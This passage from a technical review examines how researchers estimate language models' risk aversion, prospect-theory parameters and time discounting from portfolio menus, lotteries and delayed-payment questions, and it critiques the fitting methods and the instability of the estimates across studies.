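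The choice of menus matters much less for b. Replacing the D-optimal menus with random ones changed b by at most 12%. The random menus also settle a doubt about the main estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, which uses only 200 of the 680 D-optimal menus because the rest failed the filters for valid answers. All 680 random menus passed and gave nearly the same b.

Random menus do reveal problems with the rest of the model. R² falls from around 0.9 to between 0.48 and 0.71. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because random menus have smaller differences in return and R, which leaves less variation to explain. For example, if the misfit has a variance of 1, R² is 0.90 when the predicted gaps have a variance of 9 and 0.60 when they have a variance of 1.5, even though the formula is equally accurate in both cases. But the estimate of κ also rises for every language model, by 25% to 47% for all except Llama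 3.1 8B. If the true κ were constant, the estimate would have stayed about the same. Probably the logit gap grows less than proportionally with the utility difference, so the extreme menus chosen by the algorithm give a flatter slope. This kind of flattening leaves b roughly unchanged, because it doesn't affect which portfolios have equal utility. But it makes κ, and the choice probabilities predicted from it, depend on the menus.

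Written reasoning lowered b for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and raised it for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. The four estimates ended up closer together, between 0.0039 and 0.0097, but Gemma 2 moved from third place to first. Position bias, measured in logits, rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2, while Qwen's switched from favouring A to favouring B more strongly. Some of the increase reflects a higher κ, but the bias also grew in all four models when measured in percentage points of return. A default measured from the first token is therefore a poor guide to what the same model recommends after reasoning.

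A larger change of format can reverse the order of two models. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro the questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab uses to assess its clients. They ran it 100 times per model, telling each model only that it was an individual investor. GPT-4o, in the same version that Buchanan and Foster tested, scored 24.7 on risk tolerance against Llama's 19.7, so it was the less cautious of the two. In the portfolio menus it was the more cautious, with a b of 0.007 against 0.005. The questionnaire doesn't measure exactly the same thing, since it also asks about investment knowledge and past holdings. Even so, a bank choosing the more conservative of the two models would pick a different one depending on the test.

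Describing the investor in the prompt also easily overrides the defaults. When Cho and colleagues asked the models to answer as a risk-averse person, average scores were between 9 and 11, and for a risk-seeking person they were between 34 and 39. Without such a description, the models differed by about five points. A model's default risk aversion therefore matters mainly when the user has said nothing about risk.

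### Where quadratic utility stops making sense

The utility function behind V = μ − bR is x − bx², which peaks at a return of 1/(2b). Pulley (1981), in *A General Mean-Variance Approximation to Expected Utility for Short Holding Periods*, lists two implausible implications of quadratic utility: this satiation point, and that investors become more averse to a risk of a given dollar size as they get richer.

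Qwen 3 8B's fitted utility peaks at a return of 164%, which few portfolios on the menus would reach. Ministral's peaks at 44%, so taken literally, it values a gain of 60% no more than a gain of 28%. The prompts don't specify the shape of the distribution, but if returns are normal, the riskiest portfolio on the grid with the highest expected return, at 18% and a spread of 55%, would beat 44% about a third of the time. A portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a spread of 30% would do so 13% of the time. Part of Ministral's measured risk aversion is therefore an aversion to very high returns.

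R also includes the squared mean, so a higher expected return counts partly as risk. If the expected return rises from 17% to 18% with the same spread, Ministral's fitted utility increases by only 0.6 points.

*Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) discusses an argument by the insurance theorist Karl Borch that shows how this can go wrong, and illustrates it with two lottery tickets. The first pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and the second pays 45 or −5. Everybody should prefer the second. But the first has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, and the second has 20 and 25, so a menu that shows only these numbers makes the choice look like an ordinary trade-off between return and risk. A quadratic chooser with b above 0.0143 would take the first ticket, because 45 is so far past the peak of its utility function that it has lower utility than 25. All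 twelve estimates of b are below 0.0143, though not by much for Ministral.

Borch concluded that indifference curves over mean and spread cannot exist. Johnstone and Lindley consider this too strong. They conclude only that, given two combinations of mean and standard deviation, nobody can be indifferent between every asset with the first and every asset with the second. The prompts given to the language models therefore leave out information that a rational investor would need. A model may make its own assumption about the distribution, in which case b reflects both that assumption and the model's attitude to risk.

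The formula has a good defence as an approximation. In *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, Markowitz (2014) argues that using mean and variance doesn't require believing in quadratic utility or normal returns, only that a careful choice based on them comes close to maximising expected utility for many risk-averse investors. Whelan reaches a similar conclusion without either assumption, and finds that a more exact formula hardly changes the mix of risky assets. But he tests this on monthly US returns, and the approximation depends on extreme outcomes being moderate. Annual spreads of up to 55% meet that condition much less well.

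Within the range of the grid, b therefore seems a reasonable summary of the trade-off between the two numbers in the prompt. The experiment does not provide the evidence needed to convert b to a utility function over dollars, or to use it to predict a model's choice between gambles with stated payoffs.

### Installing a known preference

To test whether their procedure recovers a known b, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which means that they adjusted its weights with further training. They picked a target value b* and computed the logit gap that it implies for each training menu:

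target gap = κ × (Δμ − b*ΔR)

Training then reduced the difference between this target and the model's actual gap. Additional penalties applied to favouring a label, answering with something other than a label, and changing the odds when a dominated third portfolio appeared. The researchers trained one nearly risk-neutral model and one risk-averse model, and estimated b on menus left out of both models' training.

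| Target b* | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.000081 to 0.000093 | 0.999 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.00453 to 0.00459 | 0.994 |

Neither target lies within the 95% confidence interval implied by the printed standard errors, although Buchanan and Foster write that both do. The estimates miss by about four and three and a half standard errors, respectively. These misses are tiny in practical terms. On the menu with a cutoff of 0.0054, they change the utility difference between the two portfolios by 0.01 and 0.07 percentage points of return. They may come from imperfect training rather than estimation error, since the first model's true b could be 0.000087.

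In this test of parameter recovery, the procedure returns b almost exactly when a model's logits follow the quadratic formula. The test does not show whether an untrained model follows the formula, and the lower R² values on random menus suggest that the seven original models follow it only approximately.

Training also made the models less sensitive to irrelevant features. Both trained versions scored about 0.99 on identical portfolios, up from 0.84 for the original Llama. In the risk-averse version, the shift caused by adding a dominated third option was equivalent to about 0.6 percentage points of return, down from about 4.2 in the original. Its score on that test still fell from 0.92 to 0.80, because its κ is nearly 20 times as high as the original's.

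An earlier version of the training, without the penalties for label preference and third-option effects, recovered b just as well but scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on the third-option test for the low and high targets. So b can be estimated accurately from two-option menus even when adding an option changes the odds. Buchanan and Foster tested the original models with reworded prompts but report no such test for the trained ones, so it is unclear whether an installed b of 0.0045 would hold with the compact table, which moved Llama's own b from 0.0091 to 0.00015.

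## Lottery choices fitted with CRRA and prospect theory

Portfolio menus that show only a mean and a spread yield a single risk coefficient, b. Lotteries with stated payoffs and probabilities can reveal more, because researchers can vary the size, sign and probability of payoffs separately. Since 2024, several teams have given such lotteries to language models and fitted CRRA utility or prospect theory to the answers. Their main estimates for lotteries with stated probabilities range from 0.40 to 1.33 for α and from 0.01 to 1,000 for λ. Much of this variation comes from the menus and fitting methods rather than the models.

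### Separating curvature from probability weighting

If a gamble pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, prospect theory gives a certainty equivalent C that satisfies

C/x = w(p)^(1/α)

The chooser who values an even chance of $100 at $40 could have α = 0.76 with no probability distortion, or α = 1 with w(0.5) = 0.40. Lotteries at other probabilities can distinguish these explanations only because the usual weighting function has a fixed functional form with one parameter, γ. If w could take any form, an analyst could pick any α, set w(p) = (C/x)^α, and reproduce every certainty equivalent exactly.

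Gambles with two non-zero prizes do not depend on this assumption. Suppose the same chooser faces an even chance of $100 or $50. With α = 1 and a weight of 0.40 on the better prize, the gamble is worth $70 to her. With α = 0.76 and no distortion, it is worth $74. A price list with $10 steps could easily be too coarse to show the difference.

### Identifying loss aversion

Estimating λ requires mixed gambles, and the estimate also depends on α. Suppose a model starts accepting an even chance of winning G or losing $10 when G reaches $20. If α and the decision weight are the same for gains and losses, then 20^α = λ × 10^α, so λ = 2^α. λ is therefore 2 when α is 1, but 1.41 when α is 0.5, and any error in α carries over into λ. The gain that just offsets a given loss is easier to compare across studies than λ. It equals the loss times λ^(1/α).

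When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options. The log-odds between them are then κλ times a difference that does not contain λ, so doubling λ and halving κ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Adding gain-only gambles lets us estimate κ separately if it is the same for gains and losses, but λ then measures how consistently the model chooses among losses, not loss aversion.

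When the exponent for losses, α_loss, can differ from α, restating dollars as cents multiplies λ by 100^(α − α_loss), even though the choices stay the same.

### Estimates from price lists

Early work used price lists. Ross and colleagues showed each model a gamble alongside seven sure amounts and asked it to accept or reject each amount. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo switched consistently enough to analyse. Across 56 gambles, both were less risk averse than people for gains and did not distort the probabilities of gains. GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do. The fitted functions had an R² of 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-4 Turbo, but a high R² is weak evidence for these functions because certainty equivalents rise with the size of the gamble, and almost any sensible formula captures that. The sample prompt also included the gamble's expected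 value, which makes a nearly linear result less surprising.

*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses three lists of lottery choices that Tomomi Tanaka, Colin Camerer and Quang Nguyen developed for a study in Vietnam. Two lists contain only gains, and the third mixes gains with losses. Each switching point gives a pair of inequalities, and the estimate is the midpoint of the parameter range that satisfies them all. The method has no noise term. Over 300 runs per model, the average exponent α (1−σ in the paper's notation) was 0.40 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.69 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.50 for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

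The average λ was 1.48 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.33 for Gemini and 6.32 for Claude. Claude's average is imprecise because it combines very wide ranges of λ. The mixed list has only seven rows, and at Claude's usual α of about 0.695, the cutoffs for the last two rows are λ values of 4.8 and 9.16. The highest λ recorded for Claude is also 9.16. In the runs with that value, Claude probably never switched to the riskier option, which would show only that its λ was at least 9.16.

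A later replication on an open-weight model shows that λ can be misleading when gains and losses have different exponents. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) ran 56 gambles 100 times each on Qwen2.5 32B, with amounts from 20 to 200. They estimated α at 1.06 for gains and 0.93 for losses, γ at 1.00 for gains and 0.80 for losses, and λ at 1.54. They interpret this λ to mean that a gain must be about 1.5 times the loss to break even.

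Their own estimates imply otherwise. An even chance of losing $100 has a weighted value of 0.48 × 1.54 × 100^0.93, where 1.54 is λ, and an even chance of winning $83 is enough to offset it. The required gain is about $20 for a loss of $20 and about $152 for a loss of $200. Across the tested range, the gain required under the fitted model is therefore no bigger than the loss. If the amounts were in cents, the same choices would give a λ of about 2.8.

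When Corazzini and colleagues told the model that it was a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, λ fell to 0.80, the exponent for losses was 0.60 and the γ for losses was 0.70 under both names. Taken literally, these estimates imply that a gain of less than $10 would offset an even chance of losing $100. The fit for losses and mixed gambles was also poor (R² = 0.61), so the round, identical values may reflect limits or starting points in the fitting software more than any preference.

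### Language models in place of survey respondents

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, played people who had answered lottery surveys in four cities. Each prompt gave a respondent's age, gender, education, income and city. The models answered every question three times, and the researchers kept the majority answer. The table shows the average CRRA coefficient r.

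| City | Respondents | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

In every city, GPT-4o was more risk averse than the people it imitated. The same was true of o1-mini in three cities, but in Hong Kong it was less risk averse, which contradicts the paper's summary that both models err towards caution.

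The size of the gap depends heavily on the menus. On the Holt and Laury low-stakes list that the Nanjing survey used, an r of 0.13 implies four safe choices and an r of 0.36 implies five, so the statistically significant difference between people and GPT-4o is one row. In Sydney, an r of 1.39 means preferring a sure payment of 1 to a gamble that pays 20 with a probability of 30% and 0.50 otherwise, worth 6.35 on average. That is extreme for a model that the researchers had told to focus on comparing expected values. If the estimation used the usual logit, erratic choices could also have produced some of these high values, because of the reversal that Apesteguia and Ballester found.

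The Hong Kong menus multiplied the Sydney payoffs by 100. A CRRA chooser with no background consumption should have the same r in both, so the difference in GPT-4o's estimates must come from the larger amounts, the described respondents or the fit. Prompting in Chinese also raised GPT-4o's safe choices in Nanjing from five to seven and its r from 0.36 to 0.95, further from the real respondents' answers.

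### Repeated choices between two gambles

A researcher can ask about each pair of options separately, rather than presenting a whole list, and fit the choice shares. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, turned the Vietnamese lists into 35 questions and asked seven models each question 256 times at a temperature of 0.7. They switched off reasoning in the open-weight models and told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values. Their estimates of α lie between 0.43 and 0.60, which suggests strong curvature in every model.

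But the study's choice rule has no scale κ. It sets the log-odds equal to the raw difference in prospect-theory value, so the fitted α reflects noise as well as curvature. In the last row of the second list, the riskier option is worth $53.50 more on average. A risk-neutral chooser with a κ of 0.045 would take it 92% of the time. Without κ, α = 1 predicts almost 100%, and with γ = 1 the rule gives 92% only if α is about 0.5. A risk-neutral model with noisy choices could therefore get an α close to those in the study. The safer option was also always labeled K, so a tendency to answer K would look like risk aversion.

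Estimates of λ were even less stable. They reached the lower limit of 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the upper limit of 4 for GPT-5 Mini. Only seven of the 35 questions include losses, so few menus determine this parameter.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models, including intermediate training versions, with 360 people. They used three pairs of gambles, each presented once as gains and once as losses:

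- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

They also swapped the order of the options and varied whether the models had to give no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical one. The models fell into two groups. Those trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the higher expected payoff whatever the order or framing. Their choices correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of a perfect expected-value maximiser. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5 and often changed their answers with the order or the framing. Neither group's choices were close to those of the human participants.

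This is good evidence about consistency, but three pairs of gambles barely constrain α and γ. A model that always maximises expected value takes the first option in the first two gain pairs and the second option in the third, and does the opposite for losses. Since the fit uses the same α and γ for gains and losses, the loss versions add no constraint. With γ = 1, any α from 0.74 to 1.23 predicts all six of these choices. The estimates for GPT-5.1 (α = 0.87, γ = 0.81) and Olmo 3 32B Think (α = 1.33, γ = 1.16) also predict all six, although the first α suggests risk aversion and the second suggests risk seeking. The published 95% interval for GPT-5.1's α, from 1.28 to 1.35, excludes the point estimate of 0.87, probably because the software jumped between these two solutions.

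The same study gets a better measurement by replacing the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The frequencies differ slightly from list to list, which in effect adds menus. With these lists, the three leading reasoning models had α between 0.98 and 1.01 and γ between 0.99 and 1.00. Conversational models varied much more, with α at 0.83 for DeepSeek-Chat and 1.57 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

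*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) has the best design so far for measuring loss aversion. Nine models available in June 2026 each made 90 choices between a gamble and a sure option for each of 30 simulated participants. A third of the gambles mixed gains and losses, a third had only gains and a third had only losses. The amounts ranged from £0.20 to £12, and the gamble appeared equally often as option A and option B. Every gamble was a 50:50 bet, so the study can't estimate γ, and any distortion of an even chance ends up in the estimates of the other parameters.

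The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Closer analysis of two models gave 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi K2.5 and 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5 nano, depending on whether the model saw its earlier answers or all the questions at once. These values differ significantly from 1, but with an α near 1, GPT-5 nano would need a gain of only £10.05 to £10.40 to offset a loss of £10. Marks and Vollberg point out that because all the gambles share one κ, λ reflects both loss aversion and any difference in consistency between loss-only and gain-only choices.

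### Why the estimates disagree

The table lists the main estimates for gambles with stated probabilities. The last column, calculated from the parameters, gives the gain that would offset an even chance of losing $100. The calculation uses separate exponents and weights for gains and losses where a study reports them. Jia and colleagues use a different weighting function, w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^γ], which the economist Drazen Prelec introduced. In both versions, a γ below 1 means that small probabilities are overweighted, but the γ values can't be compared across versions.

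| Source | Chooser | α | λ | γ | Offsetting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 25 students | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.61 | $270 |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.40 | 1.48 | 1.18 (Prelec) | $270 |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 | 6.32 | 0.76 (Prelec) | $1,440 |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 2.33 | 0.88 (Prelec) | $540 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | $0.04 |
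| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | $35 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | under $0.01 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | $360 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | $140 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | $2,220 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | $230 |
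| Corazzini and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | 1.06 | 1.54 | 1.00 | $83 |
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | – | 0.81 | – |
| Ge and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | – | 2.17 | – |
| Ge and colleagues | Olmo 3 32B Think | 1.33 | – | 1.16 | – |
| Marks and Vollberg | nine models | – | 0.88–1.59 | – | – |

GPT-4 Turbo has a much lower λ than the students, but its α is so low that the gain required to offset a loss is about the same. Comparing λ alone would suggest that GPT-4 Turbo is far less loss-averse.

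Four models appear in two studies each, which helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the design. GPT-4 Turbo was less risk averse than people for gains when Ross and colleagues printed the expected value, and more risk averse than the human comparison sample when Jia and colleagues did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an α of 0.93 in one study and 0.50 in the other, where the researchers forbade expected-value calculations and the choice rule had no κ. In the same two studies, Qwen2.5 7B has an α of 0.84 and 0.43, respectively. Qwen2.5 32B has an α of 1.06 in one study and 0.60 in another. The study with the higher λ for this model also implies that a smaller gain is enough to offset a loss, so comparing the two λ estimates gives the wrong order for its loss aversion. The versions were not always identical (one of the Qwen models was compressed), but the gaps between studies of the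 same model are as large as most of those between different models.

Assigning a model a persona also changes the estimates, sometimes more than the persona's details do. When Jia and colleagues gave the models randomly drawn ages, education levels and other traits, GPT-4 Turbo's α rose from 0.40 to 0.74, Gemini's fell from 0.50 to 0.25, and Claude's λ fell from 6.3 to 2.6. Drawing the traits from real population statistics instead made no significant difference.

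The type of answer also affects the fitted curvature. Marks and Vollberg asked the same nine models how happy or unhappy various wins and losses would make them. When each question came in a separate prompt, the fitted exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, so a win of a few pence was rated nearly as high as one of several pounds. Ratings were usually stronger for gains than for losses. When Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano rated all the amounts in one prompt, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. Choices may look more linear than isolated ratings because a choice always presents two options side by side.

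Newer models seem closer to expected value, but the studies of newer models also used different menus. The cleanest evidence for an effect of training comes from related models given the same questions. Ge and colleagues found that α was almost the same for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (0.84) and its mathematical version (0.85), while κ for gains rose from 57 to its upper limit of 1,000. For these two models, mathematical training made choices more decisive without visibly changing the curvature, although the study's three pairs of gambles would probably have missed a modest change.

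### How well prospect theory fits

McFadden's pseudo-R², a common measure of fit for choice models, is one minus the ratio of the fitted model's log-likelihood to that of a simple baseline. Wang and colleagues called a fit unreliable if it had a pseudo-R² below 0.10 or if its predicted choice shares missed the actual ones by more than 20 percentage points on average. The fits for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B failed both tests, so prospect theory describes these models' choices poorly, at least with this choice rule.

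Pseudo-R² is harder to interpret than the average error, because it depends on how consistently the model chooses the same option from a menu. If a model chose one option 70% of the time in every menu, a theory that predicted each share perfectly would have a pseudo-R² of only 0.12 against a baseline of coin flips. This is how Qwen2.5 7B could have a pseudo-R² of 0.12 and an average error of just 5 points. A small error does not make the parameters believable, since Qwen2.5 7B passed both tests with λ at the lower limit and a γ of 3.65, which implies that it gives almost no weight to a 10% chance. Marks and Vollberg's pseudo-R² values, which reach 0.81, are not comparable because their baseline is the overall share of gambles instead of a coin flip.

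A good fit also doesn't show that prospect theory is better than a simpler theory. Marks and Vollberg compared theories using BIC, which is minus twice the log-likelihood plus a penalty of ln(n) for each parameter, where n is the number of choices. For eight of the nine models, a version of prospect theory had a lower BIC than expected value and expected utility with a power function. No theory fitted Llama 4 Maverick well. With about 2,700 choices per model, an extra parameter adds only 7.9 points to BIC, and the calculation treats repeated choices by the same model as independent. Prospect theory can therefore get the lowest BIC by capturing small regularities, including differences in noise that λ absorbs. In Cueva's simulations, BIC was also often lowest for the wrong theory.

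Ge and colleagues compared prospect theory with a regret model, in which a chooser compares each outcome with what the other option would have paid. The regret model fitted consistently worse. Ge and colleagues also evaluated their fits on held-out data, but those data came from the same three pairs of gambles. A harder test would estimate α, λ and γ from choices over one set of amounts and probabilities and use them to predict choices over another.

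Parameter estimates at the edge of the allowed range suggest that the data do not determine them. In an alternative version with a single κ, Ge and colleagues estimated λ at 1,000 for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.01 for GPT-4.1, although none of their questions mixed gains and losses. The human estimates depended just as much on the formula. For people, α was 0.04 and γ was 0.13 in the version with λ and one κ, but 0.87 and 0.79 in the version with separate κs for gains and losses and no λ. Both versions had a mean squared error of 0.004, so the data do not show whether people were extremely risk averse or nearly risk neutral.

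Near-perfect consistency causes a similar problem. Marks and Vollberg did not interpret λ when a fitted model predicted at least 98% of choices correctly, because so few choices went the other way. In a second experiment, which presented the gambles as stock trades, choices varied enough in only one of six combinations of language model and format, where λ was 1.007.

Estimates should also be stable when the lotteries are worded differently. Wang and colleagues measured how each model interpreted phrases such as "highly likely", then replaced the probabilities with those phrases. Qwen2.5 32B's α stayed between 0.56 and 0.65, but its λ, originally 1.21, ranged from 0.95 to 2.01. For this model, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, but its measured interpretations of those phrases were about 32% and 68% after rescaling to sum to one. The refitted parameters account for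 the new probabilities, but they describe choices between different gambles, so wording alone doesn't explain all of the variation.

### Risk neutrality or arithmetic

An α near 1 can mean that a model values every extra dollar equally, or that it multiplied payoffs by probabilities because the question resembled a textbook exercise. Both lead to the same choices in a simple lottery, so fitting those choices can't distinguish them, but changing the task can.

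In the first pair used by Ge and colleagues, the options have expected values of 33 and 32.64. A noisy chooser with linear utility should be close to indifferent between them, yet GPT-5.1 picked the option with the higher value almost every time. It did the same when the difference was 500 on 4,000. This looks more like a rule that compares two calculated numbers than a preference that gets stronger as the difference grows.

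Five of the nine models that Marks and Vollberg tested took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, eight of the nine usually took the sure option. Prospect theory with slight curvature can fit this pattern, but so can a rule that compares expected values and chooses the sure option only when they are equal. Offering sure amounts just below the gamble's expected value would distinguish the two explanations. For example, a chooser with α = 0.88 and no probability distortion values an even chance of £5 at £2.27 and would accept a sure £2.40, whereas a model following the tie-breaking rule would gamble because the expected value is £2.50.

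Researchers can also change how the model arrives at its answer. If α stays near 1 when the prompt does not mention expected value and the model answers without reasoning, it is more plausible that the model has a stable risk-neutral tendency. If α drops when the researcher forbids the calculation, the linear result probably depended on arithmetic. The two estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit the second pattern, but their designs differ in too many other ways to be sure that arithmetic explains the difference. Ge and colleagues found that most models' choices were closer to expected value when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation than when it asked for none, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them further away again.

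The small stakes also limit the conclusion. A person with ordinary savings should be almost risk neutral over £12 even if she is cautious about her house or pension, so a linear utility fit at such amounts is weak evidence about choices over larger ones.

The distinction matters most when a decision comes without stated payoffs and probabilities, because the model then has no given numbers from which to calculate an expected value. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) compared 54 models and found that their scores on lottery choices did not predict how risky their advice was. Measuring how cautious a model is as an adviser therefore requires testing the advice it gives.

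## Choices between money now and money later

A fitted α near 1 may reflect either risk neutrality or the calculation of expected values, and it is similarly unclear what fitted discount rates reflect. In the studies below, language models' choices imply a premium of 5% to about 2,000% for waiting a year. The early models appear much less patient than people and several later ones appear more patient, but the difference shrinks when the estimates are put on a common scale. Every discount function in this section assumes linear utility.

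### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) told two OpenAI models to imagine that they were survey participants earning tokens (an invented currency) and to answer only (1) or (2). Models sometimes decline such questions, so Goli and Singh wrote the model's first reply, in which it agrees to take part.

The sooner payment was always 1,000 tokens in one month. The later one came one to 36 months after that, and its size implied a yearly interest rate of 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or 200%. For a one-year gap, it ranged from 1,050 to 3,000 tokens. Goli and Singh asked about all 63 combinations of delay and interest rate in 22 languages, and half the time they listed the sooner payment first. They drew 100 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and ten from GPT-4, at temperature 1.

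GPT-3.5 took the later payment 22% of the time, and did so about as often at 5% interest as at 200%. Goli and Singh conclude that no standard discount function can describe the model, and they did not fit one. They call its preferences lexicographic, meaning that the earlier date always wins and the amount matters only when the dates are equal. But a strictly lexicographic chooser would never take the later payment, and it would always take the larger one when the dates were equal, which GPT-3.5 did in only 74% of cases. A model whose answers depend only weakly on the amounts would behave similarly.

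GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, so Goli and Singh fitted an exponential model to its choices by maximum likelihood. They used the choice rule from the Danish price lists, which for these questions reduces to

ln[P(later)/P(sooner)] = κt × [ln(1+i) − ln(1+ρ)]

where i is the offered interest rate and t is the gap in years. The discount rate ρ is therefore the interest rate at which GPT-4 would choose each payment half the time. For ten languages in which speakers can often describe the future in the present tense, such as German and Mandarin, the 95% confidence interval for ρ was 172% to 195%. For the other twelve, including English and Spanish, it was 195% to 221%. The midpoints are 183% and 208%.

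When GPT-4 explained its reasoning before choosing, it took the later payment 35% of the time instead of 16%, and the midpoints fell to 129% and 139%. The gap between the two groups of languages matches a pattern that some economists report in people, but the two intervals overlap when GPT-4 explains its reasoning. Individual languages differ far more than the groups do. Without reasoning, GPT-4 chose the later payment 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian.

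These rates are at the edge of what the questions could measure. A ρ of 208% is higher than all seven interest rates offered, and only one of those exceeds 183%. The formula also doesn't account for a fixed reluctance to wait. Suppose a chooser wants 10% extra for any wait, plus 25% a year. She needs 12% more to wait one month, which compounds to 292% a year, but 115% more to wait three years, which is only 29% a year. Five of the nine gaps were six months or shorter, so this reluctance could raise the estimate for a chooser who is fairly patient about long waits.

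The estimate of ρ also differed by currency, at 119% with dollars in English and 129% with kroner in Danish. Goli and Singh compare the dollar estimate with rates of 4% to 30% from earlier studies of people, and the kroner estimate with 25% and 28% from two Danish studies that also assumed linear utility.

Ross and colleagues used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 in their experiment, which offered models a choice between money now and $1,000 after delays of up to 50 years. To be included in the analysis, a model had to prefer some money to none, and the immediate sum it treated as equal to the delayed $1,000 had to fall as the delay grew. Six of nine models failed this test, and four of those six preferred $0 now to a positive sum later. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4 (R² = 0.99) and GPT-4 Turbo (0.97) closely but Gemini 1.0 Pro poorly (0.57), so a single k doesn't describe Gemini's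 choices well. All three models discounted more steeply than the people in the 1991 experiment that Ross and colleagues based their design on.

### Studies of later models

In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) asked newer models to name an amount instead of choosing between two. They gave 14 questions from an international survey to five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, ran each model 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, and took the median answer. Two of the questions asked how much the model would need in one year, and in ten years, to find waiting as attractive as $100 now. The median across the seven models was $105 for one year and $259 for ten. Across the full data set, which also includes people from 53 countries, the medians were $200 and $1,000.

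Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested the patience of a wide range of models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They scored each model on patience (how it trades time against money), on the consistency of its choices, and on its performance in a similar task with a single clear objective. Newer models generally did better on the last two, and the patience score hardly changed across 36 variants of the prompt. Fish and colleagues argue that the test Ross and colleagues used to exclude models measures consistency more than competence. A model that always takes the earlier payment is perfectly consistent, even if it cannot work out what the later one is worth.

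Fish and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that language models may discount hyperbolically. The fixed reluctance in the example above would produce a similar pattern, because the yearly rate it implies falls as the wait gets longer.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used the Kirby questionnaire, which consists of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger one after a delay of up to about six months. They estimated the hyperbolic discount parameter k, measured per day, as 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for each of Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model. The human comparison value was 0.013, so the models look five to eight times more patient. The questionnaire can only place k in a band between neighbouring questions, which probably explains why three models have the same estimate.

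The estimates of k were much higher when Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted the later sum on each question until the model's answer changed, up to 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018, which is seven times its questionnaire estimate and higher than the human value. Its k for individual questions went as high as 0.657, so no single value describes the model well. Qwen3-8B changed its answer on only eight questions. Its median k of 0.057, 36 times its questionnaire estimate, therefore leaves out the other 19 questions.

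Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B less willing to wait, whereas it had made GPT-4 more willing. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B switched to the delayed payment on only ten questions, because it often chose the immediate payment even when the delayed one reached its upper limit. In one case it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7 per day. The median k of 0.037 for this condition excludes questions on which the model never switched, so it makes the model look more patient than it was.

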